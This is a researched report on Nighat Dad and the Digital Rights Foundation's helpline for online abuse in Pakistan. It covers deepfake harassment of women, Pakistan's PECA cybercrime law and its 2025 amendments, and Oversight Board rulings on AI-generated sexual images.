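# Nighat Dad, the Digital Rights Foundation and the UN Advisory Body on AI

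## The Digital Rights Foundation and its helpline for online abuse

Nighat Dad is a Pakistani human rights lawyer and the founder of the Digital Rights Foundation (DRF), a non-profit organisation that works on online speech, privacy, data protection and the abuse of women on the internet. In 2020 she joined the Oversight Board, which rules on disputed posts on Facebook and Instagram. In October 2023 she began a one-year term on the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose 39 members served in a personal capacity. Much of what she argues publicly concerns the Global South, meaning the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. She often says "global majority" for much the same group.

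The World Movement for Democracy, in its profile *Nighat Dad*, says DRF was founded in 2012 to address the online harassment of women, but DRF's own publications date it to 2013. The organisation later took up freedom of expression and internet governance. The Internet Governance Forum, in a profile also titled *Nighat Dad*, credits it with pioneering work on spyware in South Asia.

The harassment that DRF set out to address is now called technology-facilitated gender-based violence. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, in *From fake profiles to deepfake porn* (2025), defined it as violence against a person because of their gender, committed, assisted, aggravated or amplified with digital technology. It includes stalking, blackmail, doxxing (publishing a woman's phone number or address) and sexual deepfakes. A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording made or altered with AI so that a real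 person seems to do or say something they did not.

Much of this abuse can be done without AI. In 2024, Shukria Ismail, a journalist from Kurram district whom Dawn interviewed, learned of a fake Facebook profile that paired a screenshot of her reading the news with a sexually explicit cover photo. Her relatives received obscene messages. Her parents did not blame her, but they made her give up journalism.

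### From a phone call to a police complaint

DRF opened its helpline in December 2016 as the Cyber Harassment Helpline. Girls at its digital safety workshops had kept asking for help with abuse they were already facing, according to the *2025 Helpline Annual Report* (Sarwar, Sajjad and Basit, 2026). Also in 2016, the murder of Qandeel Baloch, a social media celebrity, drew international attention to the link between online hostility and killing. DRF now calls the service the Digital Security Helpline because its staff also handle hacking, phishing and surveillance. At a relaunch in November 2025, DRF introduced an Emerging Threat Lab to study attacks on journalists, activists and civil society groups (Digital Rights Foundation, 2025).

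The 2025 report, which Dad helped to edit, includes a case from Lahore involving a 41-year-old divorced woman who had ended a relationship. About a month later, she found her picture and phone number in a public post with captions calling her a "call girl", and strangers began to ring her. Her former partner threatened to ruin her reputation unless she married him. She begged him to stop, and told her brother that she wanted to end her life.

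Her brother made the first contact because she was too afraid to speak. When she did speak, the staff gave her time to tell the whole story before discussing her options. Relatives, friends and other intermediaries brought in 491 of that year's 3,012 new cases. Most people phone (2,696 cases), but those without privacy at home can use email or social media chat.

Dad described this part of the work at the Mozilla Festival in 2026 as language-aware support that includes legal and emotional help, according to Digital Rights Foundation's *October 2026* (2026). Harassment in Pakistan often relies on local slang, coded phrases and religious insinuation, which human moderators and automated filters misread and dismiss as harmless, as Dawn reported in *Digital Rights Foundation warns of rising digital threats against vulnerable communities*. A helpline worker who understands the insult can explain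 it to the platform.

The staff then gave the woman digital security advice and guided her through a complaint to the National Cyber Crime Investigation Agency (NCCIA), which handles complaints under PECA, Pakistan's main cybercrime law. Legal guidance together with digital support was the most common form of help in 2025, with 1,277 cases. The agency registered her complaint, but the man kept posting from other accounts. The posts began to come down only after repeated follow-ups.

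When a platform's ordinary reporting form fails, the helpline can escalate the case through a "trusted partner" channel, a direct line that companies give to selected organisations. DRF sent 221 escalations in 2025, 133 of them to Meta's platforms. WhatsApp took 1.5 days on average and TikTok 1.6, compared with 5.4 for Facebook and 6.1 for Instagram. Some cases took 28 to 90 days or longer. YouTube rejected a high proportion, usually with a standard reply that the content broke no rule.

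The police are harder to reach. DRF referred 79% of its 2,586 cyber harassment cases, or roughly 2,040, to the NCCIA, but the agency has offices in only 15 cities, and just 51% of the harassment cases came from those cities. Its online portal often fails to respond, and when it does, complainants still have to appear in person, which is a serious obstacle for a woman who has told nobody at home. DRF's own lawyers can help a small share of these people. They supported 68 people in person during the year, according to Digital Rights Foundation's *Rise in Cases Involving Minors Flags Urgent Child Online Safety Crisis* (2026). Even a registered complaint may not bring a result. After nearly a year, the agency closed one woman journalist's case because it could not trace the IP addresses behind the fake accounts.

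It is hard to tell how well the help works. All 39 people in DRF's client poll were satisfied, and 37 said the digital help had reduced the risk they faced. But DRF polled only selected clients, and its confidentiality rules often stop staff from contacting people again, so the poll probably misses many people whose cases went badly.

### What the case totals measure

DRF counted 3,012 new cases in 2025. Digital Rights Foundation's *Digital Security Helpline 2024* gives 3,171 for 2024, and Digital Rights Foundation (2024) reported 2,473 for 2023. Imran (2023), in *DRF’s reports over 2,500 cases of digital harassment in 2022*, put the 2022 figure at 2,695 and the total since the launch at 14,376. Adding the three later years to that total gives 23,032, the cumulative figure DRF published in 2026, so the series is at least internally consistent.

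The helpline's caseload fell by 5% in 2025. Cyber harassment cases also fell, from the 2,741 that The Truth International reported for 2024 to 2,586, although DRF described a "sustained surge" in its press release. ProPakistani's *Pakistan's Online Harassment Problem Is Getting Worse* (2026) gave an even stronger impression of growth, from 2,029 cases in 2024 to 3,012 in 2025, but its 2024 figure covers only May to December. The monthly average was about 254 cases in that period and 251 in 2025.

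Women brought 57% of the 2025 cases and men 42%. The share of women was similar in 2022, at about 58.6% according to Dawn. The kinds of abuse differ more by gender. In the figures below from Sarwar and colleagues, one case can count under several kinds of abuse.

| Kind of complaint, 2025 | Women and transgender women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 343 | 54 |
| Hacking | 317 | 281 |
| Image-based abuse | 295 | 60 |
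| Sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) | 260 | 33 |
| Financial fraud | 203 | 469 |
| Defamation | 160 | 57 |
| Intimate images shared without consent | 129 | 20 |
| Generative AI or deepfakes | 30 | 2 |

DRF sometimes presents all 2,586 cyber harassment cases as technology-facilitated gender-based violence, which overstates the number. Men brought 1,279 of the year's cases, and only 426 cases fell outside cyber harassment, so at least 853 of the harassment cases came from men. Some of those men may well have faced abuse because of their gender, but most probably did not, given how many of the men's cases involved fraud and hacking.

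The totals also can't give a rate of abuse in the population, because a caller needs a phone, has to know that the helpline exists and has to dare to use it. Sarwar and colleagues cite industry figures showing that 58% of Pakistani women own a mobile phone, compared with 93% of men. Social media was where 75% of the helpline's callers first heard of it. Punjab supplied 69.5% of cases within Pakistan and the mountainous region of Gilgit-Baltistan 0.26%, a gap that DRF attributes partly to population and partly to access. The count is best read as a minimum. It can rise because of more abuse or better publicity, and fall because callers give up.

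Surveys can include people who never call the helpline, but their results depend heavily on who is surveyed. Pakistan's National Commission on the Status of Women found that almost 40% of the women it surveyed had faced online bullying or harassment, according to Dawn. *Undress, Redress, Oppress* (Sajjad, 2025) reports that a 2018 DRF survey put the share at 72%.

Dawn cited DRF research on women in media, in which 55% had experienced online abuse and only 14.2% had sought help. Dawn also reported 92 cybercrime convictions from 1,375 cases in 2023, or 6.7%. These percentages shouldn't be multiplied, because the conviction figures cover cybercrime in general and the survey covers one profession. But they are consistent with an explanation Dad gave to the German broadcaster DW after a man murdered Sana Yousaf, a 17-year-old content creator, in 2025. She said abusers have "this sort of trust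 in the system that it won't work" for victims, which would mean that low reporting and few convictions reinforce each other.

### Generative AI in the caseload

DRF became aware of generative AI, software that produces images, video or speech on request, largely through politics. Dawn reported in *Report notes use of AI for violence against women* (2024) that DRF's helpline report for 2023 described AI-made content targeting women in public life near the general election. In 2024, a sexualised deepfake of Azma Bokhari, Punjab's information minister, began circulating. In November 2025, a fabricated video showed Benazir Shah, a fact-checking editor, dancing in a London bar. Sajjad found the video still on X after Shah had exposed it and users had reported it.

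Dad told Dawn in December 2025 that the helpline had seen a steady rise in deepfake pornography, doctored images, voice manipulation and AI impersonation, mostly against women in the public eye. But Sarwar and colleagues counted only 32 cases of generative AI or deepfake abuse in 2025, about 1% of the total and fewer than in 2024. They cautioned that the harm may not be shrinking, since DRF's other research suggested growing use of manipulated images around news events. Some AI cases may also be recorded under DRF's much larger category of image-based abuse, which includes edited pictures, because victims often cannot know which software an abuser used.

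Dad's claim that AI has made abuse easier is better supported than her claim about how common it is. "With just a photo and a free app, anyone can manufacture a scandal," she told Dawn. This used to take some skill with editing software. She later overstated the problem by saying that nearly one in four women globally already experience AI-enabled abuse. Sarwar and colleagues take that figure from a UN Women study of women in public life, who are much more likely to be targeted than women in general.

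Some AI abuse is unlikely to be reported to a helpline because its target is dead. In June 2026 a seven-year-old girl was found raped and murdered in the city of Sargodha. For Digital Rights Foundation's *Violation Even After Death* (2026), Maria Nazar and Sara Imran analysed more than 60 posts and comments about the case on TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. On TikTok they found more than 20 accounts devoted to the case, each posting at least four or five AI-generated videos a day. The videos used the likenesses of the child and the alleged killer, dramatised the crime and often invited sympathy for him. Some accounts were new. Others had switched from their usual low-grade AI content, which suggests they were chasing views.

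Twenty accounts at that pace would produce 80 to 100 videos a day, or 560 to 700 in a week. These rough totals could be too high, because the accounts appeared over about a week and may not all have been active every day. They could also be too low, because "more than 20" and "at least" indicate minimums. The sample of 60 posts and comments is small compared with that estimated output. It is enough to document the kind of material people made, but not to estimate what share of all posts about the case was abusive. Posts about one notorious murder are also a poor guide to ordinary weeks on TikTok.

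### Why Dad calls faked sexual images violence

Dad treats deepfakes as abuse of women rather than as false information to be labelled and corrected. She called the helpline's AI cases "a disturbing new frontier of gender-based violence" and said that the tools intensify "old patriarchal patterns of control, blackmail, and public shaming". On this view, the abuser uses the fake to punish a woman or make her obey.

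Much of the support for the argument comes from DRF's cases, in which the harm often didn't depend on whether anyone was deceived. Ismail's parents stood by her but still ended her career. A marketing professional in Karachi, whom Dawn called Maria, lost her engagement after a former boyfriend doctored pictures of the two of them hugging and sent them to her fiancé. The television anchor Mona Alam faced a smear campaign that used a genuine video of another woman, with no AI manipulation. Sarwar and colleagues describe abusers circulating ordinary photographs with suggestive captions, emojis or music, which leaves nothing in the photograph itself for a fact-checker to correct.

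Chayn reached a similar view in *Explicit Harms of Non-Explicit Images*, based on 64 interviews, 32 of them with survivors of image-based abuse. For women in Pakistan, even a non-explicit picture can lead to forced marriage, loss of work, violence and, in extreme cases, death, depending on who sees it and how they interpret it. Interviews like these can explain how the harm happens but can't measure how often it does.

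Proof that an image is fake can still help a woman whose relatives would otherwise believe it. It also weakens the common accusation that she brought the abuse on herself by posing. But proof takes time, and the threats start immediately. Dad therefore called, in comments to Dawn, for stronger safeguards on platforms, faster removal of synthetic media, safety policies that take account of gender, and money for helplines.

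## Pakistan's cybercrime law, platform blocking and surveillance

Most of the police complaints that DRF's helpline staff help prepare are based on the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act (PECA), which Pakistan's parliament passed in August 2016. Dad wanted a cybercrime law but campaigned against this bill. She told Jamal (2016), in *The Trouble With Pakistan’s Cybercrimes Bills*, that Pakistan needed such a law and that civil society had never said otherwise. She objected that the bill gave the authorities "massive powers" and the accused no safeguards.

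### What the law punishes

Three of PECA's offences matter most to victims of online abuse. Their wording here follows Sindh Judicial Academy's *Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act, 2016* (2025), which includes later amendments. Section 21 makes it a crime to put a photograph of someone's face over a sexually explicit picture or video in order to harm or blackmail them. That describes a typical sexual deepfake, although a defence lawyer could argue that an image generated from scratch contains no photograph. Section 24, on cyberstalking, covers sharing someone's picture without consent in a way that harms them, if the aim is to coerce, intimidate or harass. Section 20 covers public statements that the speaker knows are false and that harm a person's reputation or privacy.

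| Section | Offence | Longest prison term (adult victim, where there is one) | Bail as of right since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Glorifying terrorist offences, people convicted of them or banned groups | 7 years | Yes |
| 10 | Cyber terrorism | 14 years | No |
| 20 | Knowingly false information that harms reputation or privacy | 3 years | No |
| 21 | Sexual images, real or faked | 5 years | No |
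| 24 | Cyberstalking, including harmful sharing of pictures | 3 years | Yes |
| 26A | False information likely to cause public fear or unrest | 3 years | No |

When the accused has a right to bail, the police also generally need a court's permission to investigate or make an arrest, which puts some victims at a disadvantage. The woman in Lahore whose former partner posted her picture with the words "call girl" could use section 20, because the caption was false. If he had posted only a genuine, clothed photograph, she would probably have had to rely on the weaker cyberstalking offence.

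### Removing posts and blocking platforms

Under all three offences, a victim can apply to a regulator to have the material taken down, and the regulator must act "forthwith". Section 37 also lets the regulator block any material, even where there is no victim, if it thinks this necessary for the glory of Islam, national security, public order, decency or morality. A judge reviews the decision only if the person affected first asks the regulator to reconsider and then appeals to the High Court.

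Dad repeatedly criticised this clause, section 34 of the bill. The government answered that it had copied the terms from Article 19 of the constitution, which sets the limits of free speech, and that critics were therefore really criticising the constitution. Dad replied in *Look at what we were negotiating for and what we got* (The News on Sunday, 2016) that the bill let one officer of an executive body decide what those terms meant. Her argument seems stronger. A constitution can name broad grounds for limiting speech because courts then decide how far each one reaches.

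In the same interview, Dad explained why the power could lead to whole platforms being blocked. The Pakistan Telecommunication Authority, then the regulator, could not delete a tweet or a Facebook post, and the companies followed American law. She cited the authority's earlier ban on all of YouTube as evidence. A legal analysis from LUMS, a university in Lahore, later predicted that the 2025 amendments would have the same result.

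When the news agency AFP interviewed Dad in late 2024, the main example of platform blocking was X, formerly Twitter, which the government had blocked after the February election as allegations of vote tampering spread there. In Dawn's *Deepfakes weaponised to target Pakistan’s women leaders* (2024), which carried AFP's report, Dad called blocking sites "a quick solution for the government" that violated freedom of expression and access to information. Blocking also serves victims poorly, because most of them find the helpline through social media and an abuser can still send a picture to a woman's family by other means.

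### The 2025 amendments

The amendments took a week to become law. A National Assembly committee received the bill on 22 January 2025 and endorsed it the next day, and the president signed it on 29 January. The Gazette of Pakistan's *Prevention of Electronic Crimes (Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025) sets out the main changes:

- A new Social Media Protection and Regulatory Authority takes over the power to remove content. The government appoints its chair and five of its eight other members, the remaining three are officials, and government policy directives bind it.
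- Anyone "aggrieved by fake and false information" can complain, and the Authority must decide within 24 hours. It can also order platforms to remove "aspersions" against any person, including judges, soldiers and members of parliament.
- The Authority can require platforms to register, and can block one partly or fully until it complies.
- Appeals go to a tribunal that the government appoints, and from there to the Supreme Court.
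- Section 26A creates the new offence of spreading false information.
- The NCCIA replaces the old cybercrime wing of the Federal Investigation Agency.

In The News' *Peca amendments make bad law worse, say digital rights activists*, Dad objected that the government had not consulted the people who deal with PECA's consequences, that no reliable definition of fake news exists, and that the new appeals skip the High Courts. She is right about appeals from the new tribunal, but the amending Act left section 37's own High Court appeal in place, so it is unclear which route some cases would take.

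In *Digital gag order*, an article The News published after the law took effect, Dad also warned that an abuser could now claim a woman's accusation against him was fake news and bring a case against her. She summarised the new offence, section 26A, as covering false information that harms someone's reputation. That is not quite accurate, because the section requires a likelihood of public fear, panic, disorder or unrest, which one woman's accusation would rarely cause. The danger does exist under section 20, which covers reputation. The 2025 Act removed the right to bail for that offence and let the police arrest without a warrant. Section 20 requires a knowing falsehood, so a woman who tells the truth has a defence, but she may have to make it after being arrested.

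The government's justification for the law has changed less than the law itself. In 2016 officials said the restrictions were needed against threats such as terrorism (Amber, 2016, *Critics highlight issues in Cyber Crimes Bill passed by NA*). The bill followed the December 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, which killed 141 people, 132 of them children. According to Dad, ministers also argued that "our daughters and sisters" needed a remedy against online abuse. *The Sorry Tale of the PECB, Pakistan’s Terrible Electronic Crime Bill*, by the Digital Rights Foundation, reports that Anusha Rehman, the minister responsible, said the bill contained safeguards against misuse.

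The National Assembly of Pakistan's *Report of the Standing Committee on Interior* (2025) lists the official reasons for the 2025 bill as hate speech, misinformation, incitement to violence, and platforms that do not comply with Pakistani law. Some of this is fair. Facebook and Instagram answer DRF's escalations so slowly that a 24-hour deadline would appeal to many victims, though it binds the Authority and not the platform. The bill also shows signs of haste, since the official statement promises a "Digital Rights Protection Authority" that does not appear in the operative text.

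### The conviction of Mazari-Hazir and Chattha

In August 2016, Dad said that PECA's offence of glorification would allow the police to charge the supporters of anyone convicted under the anti-terrorism law. "What happens in case of political prisoners then?" she asked.

Nearly ten years later, a court in Islamabad convicted Imaan Mazari-Hazir and Hadi Ali Chattha, two human rights lawyers who are married to each other, of that offence. The NCCIA had registered the case in August 2025, according to The Express Tribune's *UN experts raise alarm on Imaan, Hadi's convictions*. The case concerned posts and reposts on X that investigators called "anti-state". JURIST's *Pakistan human rights lawyers Imaan Mazari and Hadi Chattha sentenced* (2026), citing the judgment, reported that one post described the activist Mahrang Baloch making a victory sign and invited people to join a campaign for justice.

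On 24 January 2026 the court convicted both lawyers of glorification, cyber terrorism and spreading false information. News reports put the sentence at a combined 17 years, while Amnesty International (2026) gave ten years each. Both figures could be right if the terms for the three offences total 17 years but run concurrently, and the longest is ten. The judge held that the couple had crossed the "permissible boundary of dissent", according to Arab News' *Pakistan court sentences lawyer couple to cumulative 17 years* (2026).

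Under section 10 of PECA, a person can be convicted of cyber terrorism for a post, without hacking or attacking a computer system. Glorification is enough if the person intends to create fear or insecurity in the government or the public, or to advance a banned group's aims. This intent raises the maximum sentence for glorification from seven years to 14, nearly three times the maximum for faking a sexual image of an adult. Before parliament passed the law, the free expression organisation ARTICLE 19 (2016) called the offence "overly broad".

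UN experts raised reports that the trial court had recorded prosecution evidence while the accused and their lawyers were absent, according to Front Line Defenders' *Pakistan*, a joint statement from September 2026. On 17 September, nearly eight months after the verdict, the Supreme Court suspended the PECA sentences and granted bail, but it did not overturn the convictions.

The lawyers stayed in prison because of other cases. The police re-arrested them the same day over a 2025 protest. On 29 October an anti-terrorism court sentenced them to ten years for allegedly removing road barriers in October 2024, while the England cricket team was travelling through Islamabad. Front Line Defenders said in November that the lawyers deny the charges and consider the case fabricated. They have appealed, according to The Express Tribune's *Imaan, Hadi challenge 10-year sentence in IHC* (2026). The court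 convicted them under the Anti-Terrorism Act and the Penal Code, so the conviction isn't evidence about how PECA works.

The Pakistan Press Foundation counted 67 criminal complaints against journalists between January 2025 and April 2026, according to IANS's *Pakistan* (2026), though some may fall under laws other than PECA. *Senators Block PECA Act to Be Used Against Newspapers* (Bilal, 2026) reports that a Senate committee told the NCCIA in July 2026 not to use PECA against newspapers.

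### Can the law protect victims and critics?

Azma Bokhari, the Punjab minister targeted by a sexual deepfake, told AFP that PECA needed strengthening and that training the cybercrime unit was "very, very important". Dad had also asked for better-trained investigators in 2016. She wants the state to act quickly for women like Bokhari but distrusts the powers it would use. As safeguards, she proposes narrower offences, control by courts, trained investigators and a data protection law. These safeguards address some parts of the problem better than others.

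Removing sexual images is the easiest part. Under section 21, the person harmed or a guardian can file a complaint about them. A regulator could take the images down within hours and let a court check the decision afterwards, with little risk to political debate. This requires neither section 37 nor the power to remove "aspersions" against generals, so Parliament could repeal both with almost no loss to victims of sexual deepfakes.

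Narrow offences are harder to write. In October 2024, AFP exposed a deepfake of Meena Majeed, a provincial lawmaker, hugging the chief minister of Balochistan. It was not sexually explicit, so section 21 would probably not apply, and a prosecutor would turn to section 20, which an abuser could also use against a woman who accuses him. Limiting the law to explicit images would protect the accuser but not Majeed, and it would be hard to reconcile with Dad's view that a fake can ruin a woman without showing any sex. One option is an offence limited to fabricated pictures and recordings that someone passes off as real in order to harass. It would cover the deepfake of Majeed but not a written accusation.

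The cyberstalking offence has a similar problem. Dad noted in 2016 that a good lawyer could use it against journalists who send uncomfortable questions by email or text message. She also complained that PECA did not distinguish between public figures and private individuals. But giving public figures less protection in every case would fail women politicians, who are frequent targets of sexual deepfakes.

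Courts are a necessary check, but they are not enough on their own. A judge convicted Mazari-Hazir and Chattha, and the Supreme Court helped them after they had spent months in prison. Judges who must apply a broad offence can reach harsh results even when they follow the law. Training is not enough either, because the skills that help an agency trace an anonymous blackmailer also help it trace an anonymous critic. Both safeguards depend on parliament narrowing the offences first.

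### Surveillance and personal data

PECA also gives investigators access to private data. Internet and phone companies must keep traffic data, the record of who contacted whom and when, for at least a year. Investigators need a warrant to obtain it. A court can order live interception for seven days and then extend it. Officers can also demand the means to decrypt data.

Dad helped win some of the court controls. In 2015 she told IFEX, a network of free expression groups, that she had advised a parliamentary subcommittee on the bill but that civil society's recommendations had been left out. By August 2016 the Senate had added more judicial oversight, including a warrant requirement for users' data. She said the result was a bad law made slightly better, as lawmakers had refused her request to drop data retention or cut it to three months.

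The Council of Europe has found that several of PECA's investigative powers lack conditions and safeguards. An officer can demand specific data by written notice and has up to 24 hours afterward to tell the court. In cyber terrorism cases, a senior officer can search a home without a warrant if the evidence might otherwise disappear. Because glorification can count as cyber terrorism, a post on X could be enough to allow such a search.

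In 2015 the Supreme Court learned that the ISI, Pakistan's main military intelligence service, had tapped nearly 7,000 phones in one month, according to Dawn's *Digital democracy*. In *Prevention of Electronic Crimes Bill*, a guest post for a British privacy group, Dad and Chaudhry objected to governments giving security agencies sweeping powers with little public oversight. PECA provides little such oversight. Section 19 punishes unauthorised interception, but section 55 protects the lawful powers of state institutions that act in good faith. This matters for DRF's work on spyware, software that secretly copies what is on a person's phone, because a victim would have to show that the state lacked authority to use it. That is very hard when the authorisation is secret.

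Concern about monitoring grew in 2025. The Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies and academics, referred to "continued monitoring and restriction of internet access" in its *GNI Letter on Ongoing Digital Repression in Pakistan* (2025). Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) linked the PECA amendments to the spread of "intrusive digital surveillance technologies". According to Digital Rights Monitor, DRF and two other organisations warned that a separate plan for a Digital Nation Authority, which would oversee digital identity and data laws, would enable state surveillance. These are advocacy groups' warnings about powers and their likely use, and they don't establish how many people the state watches.

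Pakistan still had no personal data protection law in August 2026, when Khan (2026) argued in *Pakistan can no longer wait for personal data protection law* that repeated incidents showed the harm caused by delay. DRF has long wanted such a law. PECA punishes officials and companies that leak personal data to cause harm, but it sets no general limit on what they may collect. Such a limit would help both victims and critics, because a stalker or an intelligence officer cannot get a phone number from a company that never stored it. How much a data protection law would restrain surveillance depends on whether it binds the security agencies.

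## The Oversight Board and AI-made sexual images

In 2020 Dad joined Facebook's Oversight Board, which can order the company to delete posts. She had pointed out in 2016 that Pakistan's telecommunications regulator could not delete a Facebook post. The company announced the board's first 20 members in May 2020, including four co-chairs who had helped select the others, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan's Nighat Dad named as member of Facebook's oversight board*. The board planned to grow to about 40 members, but in December 2026 its *Get to Know Our Board Members* page listed 20, including Dad.

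People can appeal to the Board when Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has removed their post, or when they reported someone else's post and Meta left it up. Meta can also refer its decisions to the Board. The Board chooses which cases to hear, collects public comments and sends Meta questions. A panel of five members decides each case, and a majority of the full Board must approve the result. Meta must follow the ruling on the post. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's wider rules, and Meta must respond to these recommendations but may decline them.

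The Board takes its test from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the UN treaty that limits when states may restrict speech. A restriction needs a clear rule and a legitimate aim, and it must be the least intrusive measure that would work. The last requirement matters for deepfakes because a warning label restricts speech less than removal.

### Two fake nudes, two responses

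In April 2024 the Oversight Board took up two cases of sexual deepfakes together to examine whether Meta moderates consistently across the world, according to Neowin's *U.S. isn't the world*. The facts below come from the Board's ruling, *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024).

An Instagram account that shared only AI-made images of Indian women posted a picture of an Indian public figure, showing her naked from behind with her face visible. The same set of images included a similar picture of her in beachwear, probably the source for the fake. A user reported the nude picture as pornography. Nobody at Meta reviewed the report within 48 hours, so the system closed it automatically. The user appealed, and the system closed the appeal too. Meta removed the picture only after the Board selected the case.

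The American picture appeared in a Facebook group for AI creations. It showed a nude woman being groped, and the caption named the public figure she resembled. Another user had already posted an identical picture, which Meta's specialists had removed and added to a Media Matching Service bank. The bank stores digital fingerprints of banned images and takes down copies. Meta's software removed the new post automatically. The user who posted it appealed the removal, saying they had wanted to entertain people.

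The Board asked Meta why it had banked only the American picture. Meta replied that news reports had shown that picture was spreading, and that it had no such reports about the Indian one. Meta's stated reason was therefore publicity rather than nationality, though the two are hard to separate if victims from some countries get more press attention. Two posts are too few to show how often this happens. The Board was more worried about private individuals, whose cases the press will probably never cover.

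On 25 July 2024 the Board ruled that both pictures broke Meta's ban on "derogatory sexualized photoshop". It overturned the original decision on the Indian picture and upheld the removal of the American one. It held that a label would not be enough, because the harm comes from people sharing and viewing the image, not only from believing it is real. DRF later gave an example in *Board to Address Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation* (2026). According to a helpline caller, an actor's brother knew that pictures of her were fake but said he would kill her if anyone else saw them.

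The ban was hard to find because it was in Meta's rules on bullying, although many people post sexual fakes to gain an audience or make money rather than to bully. The RATI Foundation, an Indian organisation that helps victims get such images removed, told the Board it had never heard of the ban. The Board wanted Meta to move it to the rules on adult sexual exploitation, which already covered real intimate pictures shared without consent.

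The Oversight Board considered asking Meta to presume that all intimate imagery is non-consensual, but decided against it, concluding that this would remove too much legitimate content and that Meta's automated tools could not yet handle it. The Board also criticised the automatic closing of reports, but made no recommendation because it lacked information on how Meta used the practice elsewhere.

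### What Meta changed

Meta at first said only that it would review the recommendations, according to Reuters' *Meta oversight board tells company to clean up rules on AI-generated pornography* (2024). In October 2025, Meta added AI-generated imagery to its rules on non-consensual intimate images. The Board assessed the results in a 2026 ruling, *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*.

| Recommendation in 2024 | Position in 2026 |
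|---|---|
| Move the ban into the sexual exploitation rules | Meta added AI images to those rules but kept the old ban under bullying. It considers the recommendation implemented; the Board considers it "reframed" |
| Replace "derogatory" with "non-consensual" | Meta does not expect to make this change |
| Replace "photoshop" with a broader term | Meta says it is still updating the wording |
| Treat signs of AI generation or manipulation as evidence of non-consent | Meta changed its definition of intimate imagery but does not accept AI generation as such evidence |

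The last recommendation would have made a difference in the 2026 case. In September 2025 an Instagram user posted an eight-second video of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Meta's software flagged the video the next day and two users reported it soon afterwards, but no human reviewed it. One of the users who reported it told the Board that it was an AI-made impersonation of a friend, who had already closed her account.

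When the Board raised the case, Meta's experts left the video up and restricted it to adults. They said they had no indication that the woman was "a real person", because she had not reported it. If she had, they would have removed it.

Meta had some reason for caution, because it cannot easily check whether a stranger speaks for the woman in a video, and a false complaint could take down something consenting adults chose to share. The Oversight Board still ordered Meta to remove the video. It also recommended letting users designate "connected accounts", such as friends or relatives, to report abuse on their behalf.

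This would deal with Meta's worry about strangers, but it probably wouldn't have helped the woman in this case, because someone without an account can't name a friend in the settings. To cover such cases, some Board members suggested that Meta also consider reports from other users who recognise the victim. Relatives may be the wrong choice for many women in Pakistan. According to Sarwar and colleagues, most women who contact the helpline don't want their families involved.

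### Removal or a label?

The Board has been readier to accept labels in other deepfake cases, where the main harm is deception. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* reported that in November 2025 the Board let Meta leave up a manipulated protest video that about 100,000 people had seen, but said it needed a "High-Risk" label. In a fraud case, however, the Board ruled against a gambling advert with a deepfake of the footballer Ronaldo Nazário, which had drawn more than 600,000 views and 50 reports, according to The Verge Today's *The Oversight Board says Meta has an AI deepfake problem*.

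In September 2026, in *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Oversight Board ordered the removal of a video that made a Scottish councillor appear to say refugees were welcome "even if they rape our women". The Board ruled that the video was hate speech against refugees, but a minority saw it as an attack on the councillor's supposed views. The majority would have left it up with a "High Risk" label if it had contained no hate speech. Another minority thought the danger justified removal, partly because Meta applies so few labels in practice.

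On the same day, the Board also ordered Meta to remove a deepfake of a Muslim campaigner. The original footage showed a volunteer talking about women's health education, and the deepfake showed her giving health advice she had never given (Meta, *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner*, 2026). The two rulings produced nine recommendations (Constantin, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, 2026).

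This approach leaves a problem for women whose families or communities punish them over pictures that are not sexually explicit. The deepfake of Meena Majeed hugging a chief minister contained no nudity, and the councillor ruling suggests that such a fake might get only a label. In its 2024 decision, the Board cited the reported killing of an 18-year-old in Pakistan's Kohistan region by her father and uncle after an altered photograph of her with a man went viral. In 2026 it urged Meta to judge harm in local context, but its formal recommendations still concerned sexualised content.

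### Dad's part in the rulings

The Board did not name the five panel members in either ruling on sexual images, and it notes that its decisions do not necessarily represent every member's views. Neither ruling can therefore be credited to Dad, who may have voted with the majority, voted against it or taken no part.

DRF's contribution is easier to trace because it sent public comments on both cases. In 2024 the Board cited DRF's point that image-matching banks only catch known images, while AI can easily produce new ones. In February 2026 DRF argued that an adults-only restriction could amount to "a de facto dismissal" of a victim's complaint, and the Board quoted the phrase. DRF also asked for a dedicated way to report AI sexual impersonation, which the Board recommended.

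DRF wanted Meta to presume that a private individual had not consented whenever there were credible signs of impersonation or AI manipulation. The Board largely agreed, calling AI impersonation "non-consensual by default" and asking Meta to list sexualised impersonation of real people as a sign of non-consent. But experts the Board consulted had made similar arguments, so DRF may have reinforced a view that Board members already held.

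The Board was less careful with one of DRF's claims. It wrote that the helpline's cases of AI-generated image abuse included Pakistani women in Italy and the UK who were later murdered in honour killings. DRF mentioned such killings in its submission but did not say that AI images were involved.

Dad also has a potential conflict of interest, because her organisation regularly makes arguments to a body on which she sits. Digital Rights Foundation (DRF) lists comments on at least two earlier Board cases among its publications. When the Board cited DRF in 2024 and 2026, it did not mention her position or say whether she had stepped aside from the cases. Her Board membership is public and DRF signs its comments, but it would have been better to disclose the connection in each ruling.

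### DRF's ties to Meta

DRF's helpline also escalates cases directly to Meta through the company's trusted partner channel. Meta counts a trusted partner's report as evidence that the woman pictured did not consent, so DRF can help get an intimate image removed even when she has not reported it herself.

DRF's relationship with Meta goes beyond reporting. Dawn's *Facebook to launch digital literacy programmes in Pakistan next year* reports that Facebook named DRF as a local partner for programmes planned for 2020. PhoneWorld's *Meta introduces special initiatives for online safety of women in Pakistan* calls DRF Meta's partner organisation in the country. The article is about StopNCII, which lets people block an intimate picture by sharing its digital fingerprint instead of the picture. Neither article mentions a payment, and it is unclear whether Meta has ever funded DRF.

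When Dad joined the Board, she wrote on Twitter that she believed in its "power, influence & independence", as Dawn's *Digital rights activist Nighat Dad part of Facebook's 'supreme court' for content* (2020) reported. Her statement was a prediction, since the Board had not yet heard a case.

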